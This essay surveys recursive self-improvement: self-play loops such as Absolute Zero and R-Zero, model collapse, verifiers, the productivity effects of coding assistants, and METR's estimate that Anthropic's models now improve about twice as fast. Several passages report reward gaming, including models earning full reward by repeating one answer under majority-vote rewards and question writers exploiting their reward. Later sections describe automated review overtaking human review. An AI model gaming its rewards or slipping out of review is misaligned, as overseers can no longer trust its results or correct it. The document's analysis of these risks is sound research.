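Self-Rewarding Language Models, a 2024 method by Weizhe Yuan and others, trains a model without an answer key. The model judges its own responses, and its judgements become the training signal. Chen and colleagues call this the first widely noted "genuinely recursive training loop", because the model's judging can improve along with its writing. In STaR, the answer key stays the same as the model improves.

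The drawback is that a model makes the same mistakes when judging answers as when writing them. If it is confident in a false claim, it will probably give a high score to answers that repeat the claim, and training on those answers makes it more confident. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Chuyi Tan and others, which found that rewards tied to a model's confidence were too high for its most confident mistakes.

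### Absolute Zero: Python as the referee

STaR needed people to supply the problems. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a language model that makes up its own programming problems and solves them, while a Python interpreter checks the results.

Each problem has three parts: a short program, an input and the output. As the proposer, the model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. The system throws out the problem if the program crashes, uses forbidden packages or gives a different output on a second run. The same model then acts as the solver, which is given two of the parts and has to work out the third.

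- Given the program and input, it predicts the output.
- Given the program and output, it finds an input that would produce that output.
- Given some inputs and outputs, it writes a program that fits them. Python then tests the program on other examples that the model hasn't seen.

The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, except that it is 0 if the solver always succeeds or always fails. A problem that the solver gets right in two of eight attempts earns the proposer 0.75, and one it gets right in six earns 0.25. So the proposer earns the most from problems the solver solves only occasionally, and has to find harder ones as the solver improves.

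The process started with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Training raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a small model for programming, from 56.6 to 61.6 on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 on mathematics tests, although the model had practiced only on code. The mean of its two final averages was 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected.

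Some of the gain in mathematics may have come from abilities the model already had. Another model from the same family scored 37.0 on those tests after ordinary training to follow instructions, without any self-play. The score on one coding test also fell, from 73.2 to 71.3, when the researchers used the method on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

### R-Zero: a vote instead of a referee

Most questions don't come with a program that can check the answer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) uses a majority vote instead. It trains two copies of a language model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver tries each question several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger earns rewards for questions at the edge of the Solver's ability. The two copies take turns training, using no questions or answers written by people.

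The project's page for *R-Zero* gives the scores after each round. These are averages over four sets of tests, one of them in mathematics.

| Stage | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.10 | 34.49 |
| After training on questions from an untrained Challenger | 30.83 | 36.43 |
| Round 1 | 34.27 | 37.93 |
| Round 2 | 34.92 | 38.45 |
| Round 3 | 34.64 | 38.73 |

The first round accounts for 95% of the smaller model's final gain and 81% of the larger one's. Slightly more than half of that first-round gain also appeared when the Challenger was untrained. In the third round, the smaller model's average fell slightly. Its mathematics score rose from 48.44 to 49.07, but it did worse on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance, but neither model's gains show any sign of speeding up.

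The quality of the answers helps explain this. According to VentureBeat, 79% of the answers chosen by vote were correct in the first round, and the share fell as the questions got harder.

Whether a vote helps depends on how often the model is already right. If a model makes nine independent attempts at a question with two possible answers, and each attempt is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time, so training on the vote should improve the model. If each attempt is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 27% of the time, and training on it makes the model worse. With more than two possible answers, the right one has to be the model's most common answer for the vote to help. R-Zero's Challenger looks for questions near the edge of the Solver's ability, where the vote starts to become unreliable.

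A majority vote is also easy to game. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) used agreement with the most common answer directly as the reward. A model can earn the full reward by giving the same answer every time, even if it is wrong.

### Where later loops flatten or reverse

*Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) reported six rounds of self-play with Qwen3-4B. The model's average score on four tests rose substantially at first and levelled off after the third round. Self-play of this kind teaches a model to imitate a set of good responses, so once its own responses look like those examples, it has little left to learn. The paper concludes that such methods "cannot bootstrap infinitely".

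Systems that invent their own problems can also run out of useful ones. *R-Diverse* (2026) explains that new questions can look more varied than they are, because they may require the same skill despite different wording, or repeat questions from earlier rounds despite varying within a batch. The Solver is then mostly practising what it already knows. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* cites research that attributes the plateau in long runs to question writers that have learned to exploit their reward. Once a model has learned what it can from the problems, further training resembles training it to copy itself.

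Training can fail even when a model's answers are checked well. Chen and colleagues describe experiments by Jianzhe Lin in which models learned to write code from a genuine pass-or-fail reward. The share of problems they solved on the first attempt rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes to near zero. Standard methods for keeping a model close to its earlier version didn't prevent the collapse.

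A laboratory that tracks only first-attempt accuracy can also see steady progress while its models get worse in other ways. Lin's *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wu and others in which repeated rounds of training improved first-attempt accuracy, while the answers became less varied and the models did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems. The training also favoured easy problems over hard ones.

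Many of the newer methods use more resources from outside the model. In *Dr. Zero* (2026), the question writer and the solver both rely on a search engine. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) adds a small number of human examples to R-Zero's loop and trains on questions of medium difficulty. *Agent0* gives the solver tools, because earlier loops depended too much on what the model could already do.

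Frontier laboratories now use a lot of computing power for this general kind of training. Genewein and colleagues report that the later stages of training, which often use synthetic practice tasks, have begun to match and overtake the first stage in computing power. People design and adjust those stages, so a laboratory's models can keep improving after one automatic loop plateaus, because the staff can change the tasks, the reward or the model and start again.

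### What a verifier adds

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that a loop can learn from, starting with the most reliable.

| Signal | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A proof checker | It accepts only valid proofs, but can't tell whether a theorem was worth proving |
| Running the code against tests | A program can pass every test and still be wrong |
| Another model acting as judge | The judge makes mistakes, which the first model can learn to exploit |
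| The model's own confidence or agreement with itself | The model may be confidently and consistently wrong |

The first two signals give the model new information. When Python runs a program, the output depends on how Python works, not on the model's prediction. Confidence and agreement come entirely from the model, so they can help it apply what it has learned more consistently, but they can't correct a mistake that it makes nearly every time. A separate judge falls in between, since it may have information that the first model lacks.

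*The Mirror Loop*, a study summarised by Chen and colleagues, had models from three companies criticise and revise their own work for ten rounds. Without outside feedback, the amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% over the run, and the models increasingly reworded what they had already written. After a single outside check in the third round, the revisions added more new information again.

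Another 2026 study, by Sophia Xiao Pu and others, distinguishes control over which problems enter the training data from whether the reward depends on something real. People often lump the two together as "verification". According to Chen and colleagues, the study concludes that self-play collapses by default if either is missing. The examples above fit this conclusion. R-Zero controls the difficulty of its questions, but its reward has no outside check. A system with a perfect proof checker could still fill its training data with trivial theorems.

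Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation one of the most plausible practical barriers to recursive self-improvement. As a system improves, it needs tests that are harder but still correct, and people may eventually be unable to write them. Chess avoids this problem because its rules determine who won no matter how strong the players are, but nothing similar exists for judging research ideas.

### Model collapse

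Training on unfiltered model output can make a model worse. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Ilia Shumailov and others trained a series of models, each on the output of the one before. The models gradually lost the rarer parts of the original data and then degenerated, an effect the researchers called model collapse. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that self-improvement loops create the conditions for model collapse whenever they repeatedly train a model on its own output.

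Rare things disappear first because of chance. Suppose a word makes up one in every thousand words of the original text, and a model generates a thousand words for its successor to learn from. The word has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. If it doesn't appear, the successor has no way to learn it, and neither does any later model. Common words are much less likely to vanish, so each generation becomes a little more uniform.

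Matthias Gerstgrasser and others replied in 2024 that collapse is avoidable if new synthetic data add to the real data instead of replacing them. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the first model estimates the average height of a population from 1,000 real people. It then generates 1,000 artificial heights, from which the second model estimates the average, and so on. Every batch adds a random error of the same typical size.

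- If each model learns only from the latest batch, the errors pile up. After 100 generations, the expected squared error is 100 times that of the first model.
- If each model learns from all the batches so far, the newest batch is only 1/n of the nth model's data, so it adds only 1/n² as much squared error. The total is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which stays below 1.65 times the first model's error however long the process runs.

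Keeping the real data prevents the collapse in this example, but the later models are still worse than the first one because the made-up heights contain no new information about the population. Improvement requires some way of choosing synthetic data that are better than the model's average output. Genewein and colleagues note that search or longer reasoning could provide such data for language models, as search does for AlphaZero.

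Later findings differ on how serious the danger is. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which collapse persisted in larger models and even small amounts of synthetic data could trigger it. The paper adds that perfect self-knowledge wouldn't protect a system, because the fault is in the data. Even an AI of the kind Yudkowsky imagined would therefore need a source of fresh information if it trained on its own output. Hector Zenil has argued on theoretical grounds that a system degenerates if the share of outside information in its training shrinks towards zero. In the height example, however, the error stays bounded even though the share of real data shrinks towards zero, so how a system mixes its data also matters.

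By contrast, Chen and colleagues describe image generators that trained successfully on their own pictures once researchers controlled the build-up of errors. They conclude that loops with no outside information degrade, but that such loops are avoidable. The minimum amount of outside information needed to prevent degradation is unknown.

Model collapse is weak evidence against self-improvement in general because it applies most directly to a laboratory that trains on unselected output and discards its original data. A competent laboratory has no reason to do this.

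### Does a better solver count?

Genewein and colleagues count loops like AlphaZero's as recursive improvement. They distinguish three kinds, named after ways in which humans became more capable.

- In the genetic kind, AI systems improve the code and designs of later systems, including their chips. This is the narrowest sense of the term.
- In the memetic kind, named after cultural evolution, AI systems produce data that later systems learn from or use. AlphaZero belongs here, with a fixed "genetic" setup.
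- In the cooperative kind, groups of AI systems divide up the work and specialise, and use the resources they save to grow and specialise further.

Their case for including data is that culture did far more than genes to make humans more capable over recent history. People with much the same brains as their ancestors built up textbooks, tools and methods, and each generation started from a better position. If AI systems can do the same, they could improve a great deal without redesigning themselves.

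Yudkowsky had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same comparison, because the brains hadn't changed. Both sides accept the history but disagree about whether the label should depend on a change in the improver's design or on a gain in what it can do.

The memetic category is also very broad, covering any data that save a later system some thinking, including software tools, papers and notes. An AI that writes down an answer so that it needn't work it out again falls into this category. Genewein and colleagues describe the less autonomous loops already in use as "weak" forms, and don't claim that all three kinds have equally dramatic effects.

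The opposing view is that getting better at playing games or solving problems doesn't make a system a better AI researcher. AlphaZero can become the strongest chess player in the world without getting any better at designing learning algorithms, because it outputs only moves and estimates of who will win. Its extra strength adds nothing to research input, so people have to find the next improvement to its design.

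There is some evidence that this can happen with language models too. Chen and colleagues describe an industrial case in which repeated rounds of training made lasting improvements to a model's behaviour, but the training process itself stayed the same. They use the term "scientific amnesia" for this failure to accumulate knowledge about how to run the next round.

Language models are still a harder case than AlphaZero, because a model that learns to solve programming problems can also write training code. In Absolute Zero, performance in mathematics jumped after the model practiced coding, which shows that some skills carry over. But mathematics and coding both have short problems with definite answers, so skills carry over between them much more easily than they would to research.

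R-Zero comes closer to recursive self-improvement, because writing good practice questions is part of designing a training loop. In the first round, the smaller model scored 3.44 points higher after training on questions from a trained Challenger than on questions from an untrained one, and the larger model scored 1.50 points higher. So the Challenger had become better at one part of AI research. The later rounds added little, but it's unclear from them whether the Challenger had stopped improving or the Solver had less left to learn. People wrote the rule that defined a good question.

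An autonomous system called A-Evolve-Training did much more of the researcher's job. According to Chen and colleagues, it ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for four rounds over several weeks. It proposed changes to the data and methods, launched the runs and decided what to keep. The resulting model placed eighth out of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, scoring 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry. At one point the system detected that its internal score was reaching record highs while results on the outside test weren't improving, and it changed how it chose between candidates.

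This is good evidence that AI can design training rounds within a goal and a range of options that people have set, but it isn't evidence that practice at solving problems teaches a model to design them. The process would be recursive only if the newly trained model took over designing the next round and did it better.

Experimenters could test directly whether self-play improves a model's ability to do AI research as well as its ability to solve problems. They would have two versions of a model, one from before self-play and one from after several rounds of it, each train a copy of the same third model. Each version would get the same chips and time, and would choose the data, reward and method itself. If both copies turned out equally good, self-play would have improved only problem-solving. If the version with self-play trained the better copy, and this held up over many repeats and on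 unfamiliar tests, self-play would also have improved the ability to do AI research.

Using a third model is important because, if each version trained itself, the one that had already improved might finish ahead just because it started ahead. The hyperagent experiments avoided this problem similarly, by testing different improvers on the same starting agent.

A positive result would show closure through research, which AlphaZero lacks. To find out whether the gains also compound, the experimenters would have to repeat the test over several generations of designers, each trained by the one before, using a fresh copy of the third model each time.

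## Engineers with coding assistants

Engineers direct most of the AI that helps build AI today. An engineer describes a change to a program, an assistant such as Claude Code writes it, and the engineer or a colleague checks the result before merging it into the company's shared code. To show how far this has gone, companies usually report how much of their code AI writes. But extra code speeds up AI progress only if it leads to finished work, then to research results, and then to a better next model, and some of the gain can be lost at each step.

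### Counting lines

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from low single digits before February 2025. The company's leaders have cited figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its records omit some of Claude's work and the lines not credited to Claude include files generated by other software. Google has said that AI writes 75% of its new code.

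Nobody knows how to convert the share of code written by AI into a speed-up. If an engineer lets an assistant type what she would have typed herself, and spends the time she saves checking it, AI's share of her code goes from zero to 100% but she finishes no sooner. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* criticises the measure on these grounds. The share also depends on what one counts, such as whether to include commands that someone runs once and throws away.

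Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality.

The two figures together show that lines of code are an unreliable measure of output. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day in 2024 would now merge 800. If Claude wrote 80% of them, the other 160 would still exceed her daily total in 2024, even though engineers now write very little code by hand. Presumably most of those 160 lines are automatically generated files or work by Claude that the records miss.

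AI also tends to write longer code for the same job. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, looked at developers who had done some tasks with AI and others without, and found that they added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with AI. Kwa (2026) calls his central estimate of 1.83 "sketchy", but it would shrink Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person to about 4.4-fold. He doubts that wordiness explains much more of the rise, because the newer models didn't seem much wordier than the ones before, yet volume per person went from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 and then 8 times in the first half of 2026.

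### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. It compared people who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week one year earlier, because a same-year comparison group might have included many people who used AI privately. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

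| What the developers produced | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review and merging) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work people still do. Someone has to review the changes, decide what belongs in a version and publish it, and more code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. At any value below 1, the gain from adding code has a limit, however much code AI writes.

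They also checked four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch had not. This matters little for an AI laboratory, whose training code doesn't need customers. The drop from code to releases is more relevant, though releases also vary in size. A team that publishes a new version every month may put twice as many features in each one without changing the number of releases. The data also exclude most internal company software, which is mainly what a laboratory's engineers write.

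*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's internal records to analyse 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company sells software to businesses and gives its developers unlimited use of AI coding tools. In June 2025, its technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. Because the developers took up AI at different times, the researchers could measure how each person's monthly output changed afterwards and subtract the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same.

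A developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and kept rising as she used it more. The company approached its target in the tenth month, when its output had roughly doubled and it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. At Anthropic, lines of code rose eightfold with an AI-authored share of just over 80%.

The pull requests also got larger, so the doubling was not just an effect of counting, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase. But the gain was 1.5-fold under the strictest controls for other changes at the company, and the developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. He and colleagues consider the company's result closer to an upper bound than to an average. The gains were mostly in newer code, with very little in old code.

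The extra output roughly doubled the number of pull requests each reviewer handled, and a growing share of their reviews were approvals without comment. Developers didn't undo changes more often, so there is no sign yet that quality suffered.

### METR's trials

Developers in ordinary workplaces decide when to use AI, and they may choose the tasks where it helps most. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, removed that choice. They asked 16 developers to list real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether AI was allowed on each of the 246 tasks. They measured how long each task took. Because the developers had described the tasks beforehand, writing longer code or making a larger number of small changes couldn't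 count as progress.

The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. The developers had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened them by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that AI would shorten them by nearly 40%.

The estimated increase in task time was uncertain, ranging from 2% to 39%, and the setting was hard for AI. The projects averaged over a million lines of code, the developers knew them very well, and fewer than half had previously used Cursor, the trial's main tool. He and colleagues found that AI barely helped with old code, which is consistent with this. Most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, so we can't infer from the slowdown how the models of 2026 affect developers' speed. The trial still shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI is speeding them up.

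In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, in which 57 developers did more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took an estimated 18% less time on tasks when they could use AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so both ranges include no effect.

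By then, however, the method had begun to fail. METR (2026) reports that some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him twenty, because it would be too painful if he were randomly assigned to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also deterred people. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

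If developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most, a trial will probably underestimate the speed-up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this. The time saving was about 6% across all tasks but 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The withheld tasks might have shown a larger saving. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much.

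### Why self-estimates run high

Because trials have run into problems, laboratories mostly rely on surveys of their staff to estimate productivity gains. The fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff was the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams. Respondents compared what they produced using Claude Mythos Preview to what they would have produced without AI on projects they would have done anyway. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR had criticised an earlier survey, in the company's February 2026 risk report, for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

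One problem is that people have to estimate how long their work would have taken without AI, and the first trial showed that these estimates can be badly wrong. Another is that AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher might spend six hours on her usual work, without AI, and two hours using AI to make charts that would have taken her eighteen hours by hand. The same output would have taken 24 hours without AI, so she can truthfully report that she works three times as fast. But if the charts are worth only four hours of her usual work, she has produced ten hours' worth of value in eight, a gain of 25%.

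Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers separately about the speed and value of their work. The median respondent claimed to work 3 times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven people claimed at least tenfold gains on two or more of the value questions. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may well be overrepresented.

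In one example from Anthropic, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic lists the fixes among work that wouldn't have happened without Claude, so the company apparently hadn't thought them worth four years of an engineer's time. However useful they were, it would be a mistake to count them as four years of progress.

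Even an accurate estimate of one person's gain can overstate the company's, because an engineer who finishes a task in a day instead of a week may then have to wait for a reviewer or for chips. In October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, while METR calculated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence.

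Self-estimates may still be useful for following a trend if people exaggerate by about the same factor each time. METR's respondents estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026. Even 1.3 may have been too high, since the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025, found a slowdown. The trial had different participants, though, so the results don't strictly conflict.

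### From code to research

Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so Amdahl's law applies here too, as it did to the much faster kernel that barely shortened Gemini's training. If AI speeds up four days of a five-day week tenfold, those four days shrink to 0.4 of a day and the fifth is unchanged. The week's work then takes 1.4 days, a speed-up of about 3.6 times. Even if AI did the four days' work instantly, the fifth day would remain, so the speed-up would be 5 times.

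| Share of the time that AI speeds up | Ten times as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

The first column is a share of working time, measured before AI arrived, so Anthropic's 80% share of code doesn't belong there and doesn't show that a fivefold speed-up is possible. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding and the rest choosing experiments, reading results and talking to colleagues, research would go only about 1.4 times as fast even if AI wrote every line.

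The law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, and at Anthropic they evidently haven't. If coding took half of researchers' time and every project needed as much code as before, research and the amount of code could each at most double. But the amount of code rose eightfold, so either researchers now do work that uses far more code, or much of the extra code adds little.

Kwa's model lets the mix of coding and other work change. It uses a standard formula from economics, in which research output equals the amount of code raised to the power β, times the amount of other work raised to the power 1 − β. β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. If code rises eightfold and other work doesn't change, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This result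 hardly changes when he varies how easily code can replace other work. It is more sensitive to β. If β is 0.3, the same rise in code increases output by a factor of only about 1.9.

In his model, the factor falls to between 2.3 and 2.7 if AI speeds up routine coding much more than coding where mistakes have serious consequences. Correcting for wordiness as well lowers it to about 2. His central estimate is about 2.5, and he notes that others at METR disagree.

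The weakest assumption is that people write extra code only when it is worth their time. Kwa's colleagues at METR use AI to generate many things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that maps dependencies between a project's tasks, and he suspects that some people write code with AI because it is fun. One reader of his note on LessWrong objected that AI makes it easier to test product ideas, but that people find good ones about as often as before. If research works the same way, a laboratory could run many more experiments without making many more discoveries.

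### From research to better models

Better models require chips as well as researchers. Kwa borrows a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of progress equals researchers' output raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by compute raised to the power 0.45. With the same chips, researchers would have to produce 2.5 times as much to speed up progress about 1.7-fold, and about 3.5 times as much to double it. Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI's contribution was still well short of a doubling, which is compatible with these figures.

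Corrected for wordiness, an eightfold rise in lines of code amounts to 4.4 times as much working code. That translates to about twice as much research, and then to progress about 1.5 times as fast. Each conversion is uncertain, and the estimate leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. But it shows how a real eightfold rise in lines of code could mean a far smaller rise in the pace of progress. A 1.5-fold speed-up would still be substantial, fitting a year of progress into eight months.

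### What the code share shows about recursion

When engineers use Claude to write the code that trains the next Claude, AI is helping to build AI. This meets the loosest definitions of recursive self-improvement, fits what Dean Ball calls weak recursion, and involves some closure. But a high share of code written by Claude is not evidence that improvements compound or that Claude works autonomously.

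For decades, compilers have written nearly all the instructions that chips run, but people still design the software. Coding assistants may turn out differently because they can also help with design, but the share of code they write doesn't show whether they are doing so.

The code share can't show whether returns compound, and it can't rise above 100%. A laboratory could reach 100% and then speed up greatly as its models got better at choosing experiments, or it could stay at the same pace for years. Lines of code per engineer have no such ceiling. Anthropic's figure rose by a factor of 2.3 in one quarter and 1.4 in the next, but two quarters are too few to tell an accelerating loop from a one-off gain that is still spreading through the company.

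Anthropic's own data show a gap between how much code Claude writes and how autonomously it works. Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, but three months later it led only 26% of the company's research and development. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI wrote most pull requests while developers directed the tools.

Autonomy can nevertheless grow without anyone deciding to increase it. At that company, automated review covered more changes than human review within months of the new target. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looks for the same trend in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period, at least 17% of their pull requests showed traces of AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, and the share was typically about 8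 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for it.

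## A laboratory that improves its models twice as fast

The share of code that Claude writes shows how Anthropic works, but not how quickly its models improve. Measuring that requires comparing successive models to see whether the gains from one to the next have grown. METR did this in an assessment published on 5 November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. No other outside group has described the inside of a frontier laboratory in such detail, but readers have to take much of the argument on trust.

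### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with an effort that Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts at about two and a half full-time people. They saw:

- benchmark scores for released and unreleased models;
- records of training compute and of how efficient the company's algorithms had become;
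- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances;
- staff surveys, counts of code, and spending on AI agents;
- internal documents about research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. Anthropic turned down a few of its requests for information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, so it had to rely on Anthropic's scores for them. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

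Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on missing material. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In his statement, which ETV Bharat reproduces, he argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other laboratories "a roadmap" for going faster. Speeding up other laboratories is a real safety concern, but withholding the details also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. The company was weeks away from selling shares to the public, which gave it reasons both to show fast progress and to hide its methods.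 McCandlish also promised a report with the company's own analysis within weeks.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks METR is implying that it published only the evidence it was free to share and that the full evidence makes a stronger case. METR describes the redacted evidence more cautiously, saying that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit it together. Seeing it could therefore raise or lower a reader's confidence.

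Brinsa gives an example of how much a short public statement can leave out. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but it would have been just as accurate if the speed-up had been 1.2.

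### From test scores to a slope

A single benchmark is a poor measure of how fast models improve because they eventually get nearly everything on it right. METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), which combines many benchmarks. The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing that simultaneously estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions.

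In a simple version, a model of capability C should score 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D))) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If D is 140 and a is 0.1, models with capabilities of 140, 150, 160 and 170 should score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Capability rises by 10 points each time, but the gains in test score shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then 7. The index corrects for this flattening and adds harder benchmarks as models get close to the top scores on the old ones.

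According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index (AECI) covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. A model can be scored without results on every benchmark. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to Epoch's public data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public scores.

To look for a change of pace, the analyst plots the scores against time and fits a line with one bend. The slope ratio is the slope after the bend divided by the slope before it. If Anthropic's models gained 14 points a year before October 2025 and 27 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be about 1.9. METR could place unreleased models on the same timeline because it knew when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees.

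### How firm the doubling is

The estimate depends a good deal on how one does the analysis.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

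The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most alternatives fit the data about equally well.

That assumption matters because nothing guarantees that a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Suppose a laboratory's models gain 10 points in one year and 19 in the next, but those 19 points represent only as much progress as 11 points lower on the scale. Correcting for this leaves the models' ranking unchanged but reduces the acceleration from 1.9 to 1.1.

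Both Bot Mutiny and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) report that the figure of 1.4 comes from including other companies' models. METR suggests that it may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The true acceleration is smaller than 1.9 in the first case, but 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic in the second. The lower figure falls outside the main analysis's confidence interval, so the choice of which models to include matters at least as much as the noise in the scores.

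METR lists other reasons it might be wrong in either direction. Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, and the index favours tasks with checkable answers, so broader abilities may have improved less. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

Most, but not all, of the people who worked on the project came to believe the doubling was real. They had not expected it, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends heavily on compute, so a large acceleration would normally require some other input to grow very fast. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Sceptical evaluators changed their minds after seeing the internal data, which is some evidence for the doubling,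 but it would be stronger if other people could see the data too.

### One jump or a steeper line

Before METR's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam had argued that AI capability had jumped to a higher level but was not improving any faster. The main candidate for such a jump was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had fitted a line to the AECI scores of its best models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which rose by about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, putting it about five months ahead of the trend. Claude Opus 4.7, a later but less capable model, was only 1 point above the line, within the normal error.

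A single jump can look like a faster rate of progress, but the apparent acceleration fades as more models come out. Suppose models gain 14 points a year, one model scores 7 points above that trend, and progress then continues from there at 14 points a year. The first year's gain is 21 points, 1.5 times the old rate. Over three years, the gain is 49 points instead of 42, less than 1.2 times the old rate.

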